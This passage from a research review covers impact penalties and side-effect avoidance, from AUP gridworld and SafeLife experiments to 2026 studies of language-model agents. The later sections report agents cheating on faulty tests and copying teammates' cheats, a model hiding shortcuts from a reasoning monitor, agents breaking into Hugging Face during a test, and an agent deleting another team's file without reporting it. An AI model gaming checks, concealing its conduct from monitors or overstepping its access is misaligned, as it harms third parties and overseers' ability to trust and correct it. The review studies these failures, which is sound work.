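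The essay concerned agents that training shapes directly, without an explicit search for the action with the highest reward. Its objection is therefore weaker for a system that calculates the penalty whenever it chooses an action. It is also weaker if a separate program calculates the penalty and vetoes actions, because the veto can work even if the trained system doesn't care about impact.

Language models are trained on text about rewards before this kind of training begins. Turner later acknowledged that he hadn't taken this into account, and thought it more likely than before that some systems would seek reward for its own sake. He still predicted that ordinary training wouldn't produce a system that reliably does so and tampers with the reward signal.

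Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models act on what they believe their grader wants. They gave models documents describing what the grader rewards. In one test, a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in training had to either break a promise to a supervisor or leave its task unfinished. It broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. The tendency to do what the grader rewards generally grew during training.

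This is strong evidence that a model's beliefs about its grader can determine what it does. Such a model might respond to an impact penalty by avoiding only the side effects it expects the grader to notice. The evidence doesn't refute Turner's prediction, though, because breaking a promise isn't reward tampering.

Hubinger considered checking a model's internal workings for low impact instead of adding a penalty to its training, but was sceptical of that too. He saw more promise in using the mathematics of AUP to test whether a method of optimisation favours some goals over others. Suppose one method raises the achievable score on each of three goals by 5 points. The average change is 5 and the standard deviation, which measures how much the changes vary, is 0. If another method raises the scores by 10, 5 and 0, the average is still 5 but the standard deviation is about 4.1. The second method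 might serve goals that are easy to specify, such as profit, better than the other things people care about.

Filan noted that including an impossible goal in the test, such as building a perpetual motion machine, would make every method look biased, because no method can help with it. Another commenter worried that a deceptive model might behave neutrally only during testing. Hubinger replied that the test should examine the model's internal algorithm rather than its output, but agreed that some trickery would still be possible.

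### Design problems that remain

Lindner and colleagues set aside the training problem and consider only side effects that would remain if an agent followed the best policy for its reward function. They still find unsolved problems with the baseline, the measure of deviation from it, and the penalty weight.

| Problem | Suggested way forward | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing can be dangerous | Have experts write a safe default policy | This takes time and isn't always possible |
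| An agent should undo some effects but not others | Use a causal map to protect the results of the task | The method needs a clear goal state, which many tasks lack |
| In chaotic surroundings, every action looks drastic | Compare probabilities instead of single histories | They knew of no working version in 2021 |
| The penalty treats good and bad effects alike | Use goals that reflect what designers value | Designers can get these goals wrong too |
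| Simulations assume that the agent stops after one action | Simulate the agent's actual plan | A second agent can still gain power |
| λ is hard to choose | Test the agent in increasingly realistic settings | A new situation may still need a different λ |

Researchers have made some progress on setting λ, including the self-adjusting weight that Overman and Bayati use. Turner argued that designers can lower λ gradually without causing a catastrophe if every catastrophic plan has at least, say, ten times the measured impact of any reasonable plan. In the earlier example of a modest plan (worth 0.5, with an impact of 10) and a drastic one (worth 1, with an impact of 15), no λ made the agent choose the modest plan. If the drastic plan's impact is 100 instead, the agent chooses the modest plan at any λ between about 0.006 and 0.05. Designers who start above this range and halve λ each time can't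 skip it. But a catastrophic plan that exploits a loophole would have a low measured impact, so Turner's condition would fail.

Lindner and colleagues also suggest that a high penalty could prompt the agent to ask its designers for advice. For example, an AI that runs a chemical plant might discover a free way to capture carbon dioxide. An ordinary impact penalty would discourage the AI from using the discovery, but if it asked first, its designers could approve the plan. Asking for advice would ease Shah's conflict, because the measure would only have to detect large changes, and people could decide which ones they want. It wouldn't help with Armstrong's second robot, because an agent that incurs no penalty would have no reason to ask.

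## Experiments in gridworlds and in SafeLife

A gridworld is a simulated world made of squares, usually a few dozen, where an agent can step in four directions or stay put. Researchers who study side effects build each map around one possible mistake. The agent learns from a visible score, and a hidden score records whether it made the mistake.

The box map, in which the agent can push a box into a corner or go around and push it sideways, comes from a 2017 test suite called AI Safety Gridworlds. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reuses the suite and lists the scores. Pushing the box into the corner earns 45 visible points, and the detour earns 43. On the hidden score, the corner route earns 35 and the detour earns 43. A good penalty has to make the agent take the detour, which earns 2 fewer visible points but 8 more on the hidden score.

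### Penalties compared on four maps

Krakovna and colleagues tested agents on the box map, the sushi restaurant, the vase on the conveyor belt, and a map where the agent can disable an off switch. They paired three baselines with three measures of deviation: unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility (the measure in AUP). Some versions counted only losses and others counted gains too. Each agent made 10,000 attempts at a map, and the results are averages over 20 training runs.

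| Baseline | Measure | Sushi | Vase on belt | Box | Off switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Unreachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Starting state | Relative reachability or attainable utility | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Inaction | Relative reachability, losses only, no time discount | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Inaction | Relative reachability, losses only, time discount | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
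| Inaction | Relative reachability or attainable utility, gains and losses | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Stepwise inaction | Unreachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Not run |
| Stepwise inaction | Relative reachability or attainable utility | Pass | Pass | Pass | Not run |

No combination tested on all four maps passed all four. The last row looks best, but the method used to simulate delayed effects didn't work on the off-switch map, so the paper refers readers to Turner's results for that case.

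An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 out of 1 on the vase map and 0.8 on the sushi map, where both routes to the goal are equally long and it sometimes took the dish by chance. These two maps therefore test whether a penalty creates a new problem. On the box map, the agent without a penalty scored 0, so a pass there means the penalty helped.

Krakovna and colleagues tried eight penalty weights between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty on each map, and kept the one with the best hidden score. A pass therefore doesn't show that designers could have found a working weight without knowing the hidden score, only that one exists. A failure is more informative because it means none of the eight weights worked.

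The off-switch result also depends on the run ending when the agent is switched off, as it does in this map. Krakovna and colleagues note that the result doesn't hold for a similar map in the original suite, where an interrupted agent gets stuck but the run continues.

### Removing parts of AUP

Turner and colleagues tested AUP on five maps. Three were the maps with the box, the belt and the off switch. In the fourth, a person paces across the agent's path. In the fifth, a pallet moves towards a person, and the agent should leave the pallet alone. The score included a hidden penalty for side effects, so an agent scored 1 for reaching the goal without side effects, 0 for doing nothing and −1 for reaching the goal but causing a side effect.

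The full version of AUP used the stepwise inaction baseline, counted gains as well as losses, and simulated nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the map. Turner and colleagues then changed one part at a time.

| Agent | Box | Person in the way | Off switch | Vase on belt | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP without simulation | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
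| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Every version of the penalty passed the first two maps, so those results give little evidence about which version is best. Relative reachability failed two of the other maps, but it used the inaction baseline and counted only losses, and AUP failed the same two maps when given those features. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five maps if it used their baseline and counted gains as well as losses. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for those two design choices than for AUP over relative reachability.

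The two papers seem to disagree about the starting-state baseline, which passed the off-switch map in the first table and failed it in the second. Different penalty weights may explain this. Turner and colleagues found that the starting-state agent left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, but ran the comparison at 0.67. Krakovna and colleagues could pick a much larger weight for that map alone.

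### The range of λ and the number of goals

Full AUP passed all five maps with λ at 0.67. The version without simulation caused side effects on the box map when λ was small. When λ was above 1, it never finished a task that ended the run, but it left the off switch alone only in that range. No single λ therefore gave the best result on every map.

*Penalizing Impact via Attainable Utility Preservation*, a post that introduces these results, describes them as support for setting the permitted level of impact step by step. On the box map, designers who started with λ above 1 and lowered it slowly would have reached useful behaviour before the side effect appeared. But the map has only one side effect, so it doesn't show whether a more harmful plan would become attractive before a useful one.

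The results also depended on the discount factor γ. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 on arrival and the agent is five steps away. With γ at 0.9, moving one step closer raises the attainable value from 0.59 to 0.66, so ordinary walking counts as a sizeable impact. With γ at 0.996, the same step raises it only from 0.980 to 0.984. Turner and colleagues got their best results on the box map with γ at about 0.996. Performance was worse with γ even closer to 1 because the agent needed more experience to learn the attainable values.

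They normally used 30 random auxiliary goals, but five were enough. They took this as evidence that the attainable values of different goals rise and fall together. A simplified calculation shows why so few might suffice. Suppose a side effect makes half of all situations unreachable, as breaking a vase does, and an agent with a random goal mainly tries to reach the one situation with the highest reward. Each goal then has a 50% chance of losing its best situation. The chance that none of five goals loses its best situation is 1 in 32, however many situations the world contains. If a side effect removes only 1% of situations, though, the chance that at least one of the five loses its best situation is about 5%.

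### Rewards for keeping future tasks possible

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* reports similar tests, with a better way of setting the weight. The researchers chose the largest weight that still let the agent complete its current task, which designers can check without a hidden score. They kept the sushi and box maps but moved the vase from a belt to the shortest path. They also added two puzzles in which an agent collects coins and can save time by pushing boxes into places where they get stuck.

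The table gives the average number of side effects per attempt, or of interferences on the sushi map. The agent receives the reversibility reward for being able to return to the starting state.

| Method | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two-box puzzle | Three-box puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra reward | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not run |
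| Future tasks with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not run |
| Future tasks, no baseline, learned | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks with baseline, learned | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Like unreachability, the reversibility reward stops working when the task requires an irreversible action, such as collecting a coin that then disappears.

The exact method with a baseline made no mistakes, but it ran out of memory on the three-box puzzle. Using a neural network to estimate the value of future tasks avoided the memory problem, but the agent still got about one box in three stuck, and it broke the vase in about 12% of attempts on a very simple map. Any larger world would need such an approximation, so the last row is probably a better guide to performance in practice than the perfect scores above it.

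The paper recommends the plain inaction baseline over the stepwise one, which lets a robot leave its front door open. None of Turner's five maps has such a door. The future-task maps leave out the vase on the belt. The future-task agent would probably put that vase back, because its incentives match those of relative reachability. Each method therefore got a perfect score on maps that don't test a known weakness of its baseline.

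### What the maps leave out

On these maps, an idle agent fails its task but never causes the side effect, so the experiments can't show how an impact penalty would work where doing nothing is dangerous, as it is for a car on a winding road. Full AUP also had a perfect simulator, which no robot in a real factory would have.

A more serious limitation is that the agents had almost no opportunity to game the penalty. The off-switch map has only about 19 situations, and none of the maps contains parts for a second robot like the one in Armstrong's example. An agent that learns by exploring such a map can't discover that loophole, so its good behaviour is no evidence that a more capable agent would miss it. The test with the vase on the belt comes closest to offering such an opportunity, and there a very simple learning agent did find a way to reduce its penalty that its designers didn't want.

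### SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) introduced a much larger test in *SafeLife 1.0*. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each square of a grid holds a live or dead cell. A dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies. Simple patterns can develop in complicated ways under these rules.

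SafeLife adds an agent that can walk around and create or destroy cells. Cells next to the agent stop changing, so it can disrupt a moving pattern just by walking up to it. The agent earns points for building grey patterns in marked places or removing red ones. It earns nothing for green patterns, but the designers want it to leave them alone. Ordinary agents scored well but did a lot of damage to the green patterns. The simple impact penalty that came with the game produced safe behaviour only in limited scenarios.

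*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, by Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Prasad Tadepalli, applied AUP to this game. SafeLife levels have billions of possible situations, so the researchers couldn't give each one a random reward and expect an agent to learn the resulting goal. They generated one auxiliary goal in four steps:

1. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps and saved what it saw.
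2. A neural network called an autoencoder learned to compress each screen into a single number from which it could roughly rebuild the screen.
3. That number became the reward for the auxiliary goal, and the agent spent a million steps learning how much of it was attainable from each situation.
4. The agent trained on the real task for 3.9 million steps with the AUP penalty, while λ rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

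Nobody chose what the number would represent or told the agent that green cells mattered. The agent also didn't need a simulator, because the penalty compared each action with one step of inaction.

They compared this agent with four others. Two had no penalty and used standard learning algorithms, one PPO and the other DQN. A third used AUP with a cruder auxiliary goal, a random weighted sum of the pixels in a shrunken screen. The fourth, called Naive, lost points for every cell that differed from its state at the start of the level. The AUP agents and Naive all learned with PPO, so the PPO agent with no penalty is the fairest comparison.

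The side-effect score measures how far the final green cells are from where they would have been if the agent had done nothing. An agent that never disturbs them scores 0.

| Task | AUP's task reward compared with PPO | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's | Naive compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy | Higher | 28% | Similar side effects, less reward |
| Build patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% | Fewer side effects, less reward |
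| Build patterns while new yellow cells keep appearing | 11% higher | 39% | Usually no reward at all |
| Remove red patterns | About the same | About 75% | Far fewer side effects, less reward |

AUP caused fewer side effects than PPO on all four tasks, and lost no reward on three of them. These results are stronger evidence than those from the small gridworlds, partly because the researchers tuned their settings only on the first task and reused most of them on the others.

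AUP did less well in the second and fourth rows. On the levels with more green cells, it earned less than PPO, took about 780 steps per level compared with PPO's 472, and caused nearly two-thirds as much damage. On the red patterns, it prevented only a quarter of the damage. Naive did better than AUP on side effects in both cases because those levels don't change by themselves, so its penalty on every changed cell is close to the hidden score. Naive failed badly once new cells appeared at random.

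The size of the improvement also varied between experiments. In a separate set of runs on the easy task with the same settings, AUP earned 98% of PPO's reward and caused just over half of PPO's side effects, rather than 28%. Results depended noticeably on which levels the game generated.

The agent became more cautious when λ ended at 0.5 instead of 0.1, and at higher values it eventually stopped moving. These values can't be compared with the 0.67 from the small maps, because this version of AUP doesn't divide the penalty by total attainable value. Designers would have to find a new λ for each kind of world.

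### Why one goal was enough

According to the researchers, destroying a pattern reduces an agent's ability to achieve a wide range of goals, so measuring that ability for any single goal is likely to reveal the loss. *Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner's 2020 post on these experiments, adds that such changes are usually hard to undo. The task reward makes up for the penalty only on changes the agent needs to make.

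This is plausible, but some of the results don't fit it well. If almost any goal would do, the random sum of pixels should have worked too. It cut side effects by 48% on the task with yellow cells, but barely reduced them on the other three. More goals should also have worked at least as well as one, as they had on the small maps, but agents with four or eight goals did poorly, which the paper describes as a surprise.

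This may be partly due to how well the agent learned its auxiliary goals. The researchers found that goals based on a more detailed compression of the screen were harder to learn, and an agent that misjudges what it can achieve will penalise the wrong actions, so one well-learned goal could be better than several poorly learned ones. If so, the method's success also depends on the autoencoder producing a goal that is easy to learn.

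They also tried using the task reward as the auxiliary goal. Side effects were then about as common as with no penalty, because changes in the agent's ability to do its task didn't correspond to the damage to green cells. This is a reason to be cautious about Turner's later idea of basing the penalty on the agent's own goal, although that version used a different formula and was meant to limit power.

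AUP may also have helped by accidentally guiding the agent towards useful behaviour. The researchers suspect this is why, once the penalty was switched on, the agent learned its task faster than PPO had. Avoiding side effects didn't lower these partly trained agents' task performance, although Wainwright and Eckersley had speculated that it must. They may still be right about the best possible policies, since a penalty can't raise the highest achievable task reward.

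### Later work

In the 2020 post, Turner was "pretty optimistic" that AUP would basically solve the side-effect problem for AI below human level. By June 2021 he had narrowed this view. He still expected AUP to solve a significant part of the problem when an agent physically handles nearby objects, because damaging them changes what the agent can achieve, but he expected trouble with effects far from the agent, such as on the other side of the world. His doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reprints both studies and states that it does not offer a reliable way to prevent AI agents from seeking power.

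The main results also came from agents playing the eight levels they had trained on. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) gave another method a harder test, on levels its agents had not seen. But that method trained a separate safety agent on SafeLife's own side-effect signal, which AUP never used. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli also varied the number of training levels, up to a new level for every attempt. Side effects tended to increase with more levels, but even the worst AUP settings they tried caused fewer side effects than PPO did.

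In *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators* (2021), Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh asked whether agents without a penalty become safer as they become more skilled. They trained agents to build patterns in SafeLife and tested each on 13,000 levels. They scored side effects from 0, if the agent left all green cells alone, to 1, if it destroyed them all.

| Agent | Levels passed | Side-effect score |
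|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 10% | 0.69 |
| DQN, 5 million steps | 4% | 0.23 |
| DQN, 30 million steps | 30% | 0.25 |
| PPO, 5 million steps | 68% | 0.32 |
| PPO, 30 million steps | 71% | 0.24 |

The safest agent passed only 4% of levels, fewer than an agent that moved at random, and it explored about 7% of the board. An agent can get a low side-effect score by doing very little, so the score needs to be read alongside the task reward.

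The PPO agents caused the most side effects on levels where they earned a middling reward, and few on levels where they earned the maximum. Burden and colleagues suggest that an agent is most dangerous when it only partly knows what to do, and that it should act more cautiously in that situation. The difficulty of the levels could also explain the pattern, since a level with few green cells is both easier to finish and harder to damage.

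*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise inaction baseline from earlier designs but penalises only harmful changes. Penalties that ignored gains let the agent disable the switch on both off-switch maps under at least some baselines, so this method might need a separate safeguard there.

### A cleaning robot with a known gap

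In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) studied a faulty proxy reward in a room where she could calculate exactly how far it was from the true reward. The room has 25 squares, including four dirty ones and one with a bin. A robot can carry dirt to the bin, one piece at a time, or cover it with a rug. The proxy comes from a cheap sensor that counts the squares that look clean, including covered ones. The true reward counts only dirt that reaches the bin.

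Osei first wrote two policies by hand and ran them in 20 random rooms. The one that covered all the dirt scored 24 on the sensor, the maximum, and delivered nothing. The one that did the task as intended scored almost the same, 23.9, and delivered 3.6 pieces on average.

She then trained a robot on the sensor's score. It scored 23, covering two pieces of dirt and delivering none. A second robot lost 2 points each time it covered dirt or ended a run still carrying some. It also scored 23, but delivered two pieces and covered none.

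Osei proves that, in every run,

gain on the sensor = pieces delivered + pieces covered + pieces still carried at the end.

Each piece of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view must end up in one of these three places. If designers stopped the robot from covering or abandoning more than K pieces, the number delivered could never fall more than K below the sensor's gain. This holds in every run, not just on average. Osei didn't train a robot under such a strict limit.

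The equation also shows that the second robot hadn't entirely stopped gaming the sensor. Its gain was 3 and it delivered two pieces, so it finished the run carrying the third, which Osei counts as a form of gaming. The first robot's figures are slightly inconsistent. The room starts with 20 squares that look clean, so a final score of 23 is a gain of 3, but Osei reports a gain of 2. The robot may have been carrying a third piece when the run ended, in which case the equation would still hold.

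Besides having the penalty, the second robot trained for 800 attempts instead of 500, and half of each batch of its training data came from 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's true performance fell back towards that of the first robot despite the penalty. The penalty discourages covering dirt, but the robot also has to discover the long sequence of moves that delivers the dirt. Osei trained both robots in a single fixed room and doesn't claim that the fix would work in other rooms.

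This penalty also differs from an impact measure because Osei designed it around two exploits she already knew about. Subtracting 1 point from the sensor's gain for each covered or abandoned piece would give the true reward, so designers who can calculate this penalty don't really need the proxy. The guarantee holds because the rules of the simulated room allow no other way to fool the sensor. In a real kitchen, the robot might block the sensor instead, and the penalty would not apply.

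## Language-model agents: controlled tests and incidents

A language-model agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to edit files, run programs or send email. When developers give it a programming task, they usually check the result with automatic tests. The true reward is code that does what the user wanted, and the proxy is the number of tests the code passes. Unlike the agents in the gridworlds, a language model can read its instructions, predict how someone will check its work, and write code tailored to pass that check.

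### Cheating on a faulty test

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong. Suppose a function should return 12 for some input, but the faulty test requires 13. Correct code fails this test, but an agent can pass it by cheating, for example by adding a line that returns 13 for that input. Vaid told every agent not to do this, and to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task.

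The study consisted of 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, and Vaid committed to the design and analysis of each before running it. About four-fifths of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of the code that teammates had submitted in the previous round. The record marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests and as rejected if it didn't. In the first round, 33% of agents cheated even though the record was empty.

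The cause turned out to be a single sentence that Vaid had included only in the instructions for teams. It explained that a submission would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 lone agents given the sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents given an empty record and no such sentence. Cheating was still banned, and it brought the agents no reward because Vaid wasn't training them. This fits the finding of Højmark and colleagues that a model's beliefs about its grader affect what it does. It also complicates the mathematical picture, in which the proxy is a fixed formula, because a language model works out what counts as success partly from what it reads. Designers can therefore change its goal without meaning to.

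Cheating became much more common once agents could see a teammate's cheat with an "accepted" label. In the team experiment, 94% of agents that saw one cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Another experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | No cheats in view | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
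| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating if they could still read it. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw this code (about a third) still cheated.

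Vaid considers two explanations. Agents may treat an "accepted" label as permission, which would explain why they copied the same code more often when it had that label. The record may also show agents how to pass a test that every correct solution fails, which would explain why many copied rejected code. Both explanations are probably partly right. When a note said that the test was faulty, GPT-4.1's copying rate fell from 86% to 44%, although the working cheat was still visible.

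The cheating sometimes carried over to new problems. The agents then started a second problem with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each network had one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Every agent could see the code of six neighbours, without labels. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence of copying than the experiments with planted records, because most of the cheating neighbours had chosen to cheat rather than been planted. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in these networks followed the rule.

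Warnings worked well if they came early. After three rounds, 30% of agents in the networks were cheating when the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% when the honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty. In a separate experiment with small teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82% cheated when the warning came after the cheat had been labelled "accepted".

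Because every task had a faulty test, these percentages describe what agents do when a loophole exists, not how often real tests contain one. In most experiments, Vaid also planted the first cheat. The results still help in judging how much the impossibility theorem matters in practice. Under the theorem's strict definition, the visible tests were a gameable proxy for every model, yet Claude Opus 5.5 never gamed them, while GPT-5.6 Luna nearly always did after seeing a teammate succeed. The results show that some agents game the goals people give them, but not that every agent will game every goal that has a loophole.

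### Differences between models

In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan began publishing a comparison of how often different models game their tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

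A gap this large suggests that developers can greatly reduce gaming without writing a perfect goal. But Gray Swan's scenarios clearly had loopholes, since Gemini 3.8 Flash used so many of them. A low rate shows only that a model rarely used those loopholes, and it may behave differently with others. Rankings can also change with the setting. Vaid cites a 2026 study by Hu and others in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

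### When training penalises only what a monitor catches

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) argues that penalising agents for breaking rules can backfire when the monitor is imperfect, because an agent gains as much from avoiding detection as from behaving well.

Suppose finishing a task earns 10 points. An agent that follows the safety rules finishes half the time, for an average of 5 points. One that breaks them finishes 90% of the time but loses 20 points whenever the monitor catches it. If p is the chance of getting caught, breaking the rules earns an average of

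9 − 20p.

If an agent earns 5 points for following the rules and 9 for breaking them, minus a 20-point penalty when caught, breaking them earns more on average whenever the monitor catches fewer than 20% of violations. If the monitor catches 30%, breaking the rules earns an average of only 3 points, and the agent is better off obeying. If further training makes the agent better at hiding, so that the monitor catches only 10%, breaking the rules earns an average of 7 points, and the training has made the agent less safe. Raising the penalty to 50 points would restore the incentive to obey, but only until the detection rate fell below 8%.

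Baum argues more broadly that such an agent comes to treat a safety rule as an obstacle, when it should treat it as evidence of what people want. Separate training in good behaviour may not fix this, because an agent that can tell the two kinds of training apart may learn to follow the rules only in one of them. The numbers above are invented, and an incentive to hide violations doesn't prove that training will produce an agent that hides them. But the argument explains how a model could understand a rule when asked about it and still break it during a task.

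Baum's example is from July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents' actions seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored, rather than at stealing the answers.

If METR is right, the attack shows how much a goal can leave out. It seriously harmed a company that had nothing to do with the task, even though knowing how a test works isn't cheating in itself and the agents might have used the knowledge to do the task properly. The agents had no impact penalty, but one that counted gains in ability might have discouraged the attack.

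Google has published evidence that penalties can teach a model to conceal its shortcuts. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning, the text it writes to work through a problem before answering. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the model's solutions that tend to go with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

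If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80, while the number it took without mentioning them would have risen from about 11 to 46. Anyone who counted suspicious words in the reasoning would have seen a large improvement.

This was one small run, and Google didn't release the model. But in a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Vaid also cites a 2025 study by Baker and others, in which agents kept cheating but hid their intentions once a monitor of their reasoning became part of the training reward. Developers can leave the reasoning out of the reward, but that may not be enough, because in another study Vaid cites,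 models learned to conceal their cheating when training penalised only their final actions.

An impact penalty that relies on a monitor would have the same problem, since training might teach a model to hide damage rather than prevent it.

### Favours that break other people's work

Gaming and side effects can overlap, as in one of Gray Swan's scenarios. According to Faisal, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. This freed the space but harmed people who weren't mentioned in the agent's task.

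*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) studied side effects of this kind in a more controlled way. Two agents work on separate tasks in a shared codebase. One needs a change to a file the other owns, and a reviewer is supposed to approve such changes. After two warm-up tasks, the reviewer stops responding. The owner earns nothing by helping, but it often edits the file for the other agent anyway, which the researchers call a favour.

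Some tasks are traps, in which the obvious edit breaks software belonging to an absent third team. In one, a service needs a page limit of 1,000 instead of 100. The owner can raise the limit for every service, which breaks another team's service, or add a separate limit for the one that needs it. Every trap has a safe alternative, but the tests the agents can run don't reveal the damage from the obvious edit.

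Across four models, agents did at least one favour in 58.8% of runs, and 43.7% of the favours they did on trap tasks were harmful. The warm-up made a large difference. In half of the runs, the agents saw the reviewer handle only harmless requests. In the other half, the warm-up tasks were traps, and the reviewer rejected any harmful change.

| Model | Harmful share of favours on traps, harmless warm-up | Same share, trap warm-up |
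|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 49.7% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 70.3% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 75.2% | 42.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

For three of the models, a brief warm-up with traps cut the harmful share by a quarter to a half. This is roughly the effect Armstrong hoped for when he proposed that an agent treat each correction as evidence about what else might matter.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 avoided harm mainly by finding safer edits, although it also did the fewest favours in this test. In a second test based on real open-source projects, it did favours on 89% of tasks, more than any other model. That test had no absent teams, so it didn't measure harm.

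Choudhury and colleagues then tried a penalty on side effects. They told GPT-6 Luna that both agents would lose 10 points for every test that failed in an absent team's software, and reported the losses after each task. The harmful share of favours fell from 43.9% to 24.1%, and the share of tasks with a favour fell from 77.5% to 70.5%. They also tried replacing the penalty with reports on what had broken. Each version covered 200 trap tasks, so the percentages convert into counts:

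| Version | Favours | Harmful | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or reports | 155 | 68 | 87 |
| Penalty | 141 | 34 | 107 |
| Reports of failed tests and the files responsible | 165 | 42 | 123 |
| Reports that also identified the exact change responsible | 174 | 36 | 138 |

According to the paper, the penalty made help safer "partly by reducing cooperation itself". But the number of harmful favours halved while the number of safe ones rose by 20, so the agents must often have switched to a safer edit instead of refusing to help. The penalty also discouraged some safe help. In one example, an owner made a safe change without the penalty, but with it only endorsed the proposal and left the edit to the absent reviewer.

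Reports telling the agents what they had broken reduced harm about as well as taking away points, and the agents helped more often with the reports. This suggests that much of the harm happened because the agents didn't know who else depended on a file. However, the penalty also came with some information, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effects of the two, and it involved only one model and 20 runs per version.

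A strict rule, like a flat ban on irreversible acts, also blocked useful work. In another set of runs, telling agents to change only what their own task needed reduced favours from 86% of tasks to none, but the agents that depended on those favours never finished their tasks. Keeping the reviewer available worked far better than any of these measures. Agents did no favours, and those that needed a change finished 93% of their tasks, up from 54%.

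AUP could miss this kind of harm, because an owner that breaks an absent team's software may lose nothing it could use for its own goals. Overman and Bayati's self-adjusting penalty for language-model agents would have the same gap if it scored actions by attainable value.

### Training agents to ask first

Another approach is to have an agent ask permission before doing anything it can't undo. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, trained small language models to do this. They cite ClawsBench, a 2026 test in which agents working with mock email, calendars and documents took unsafe actions in 7–33% of runs.

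Kovalenko and Redchych built a simulated office with 18 tools and labelled each tool by its effect. Some only calculate or read, some make changes that a person can correct later, and some are destructive, meaning they delete data, reach other people or move money. A program could then check any run, counting a destructive action as a violation unless the agent had proposed it and the user had agreed.

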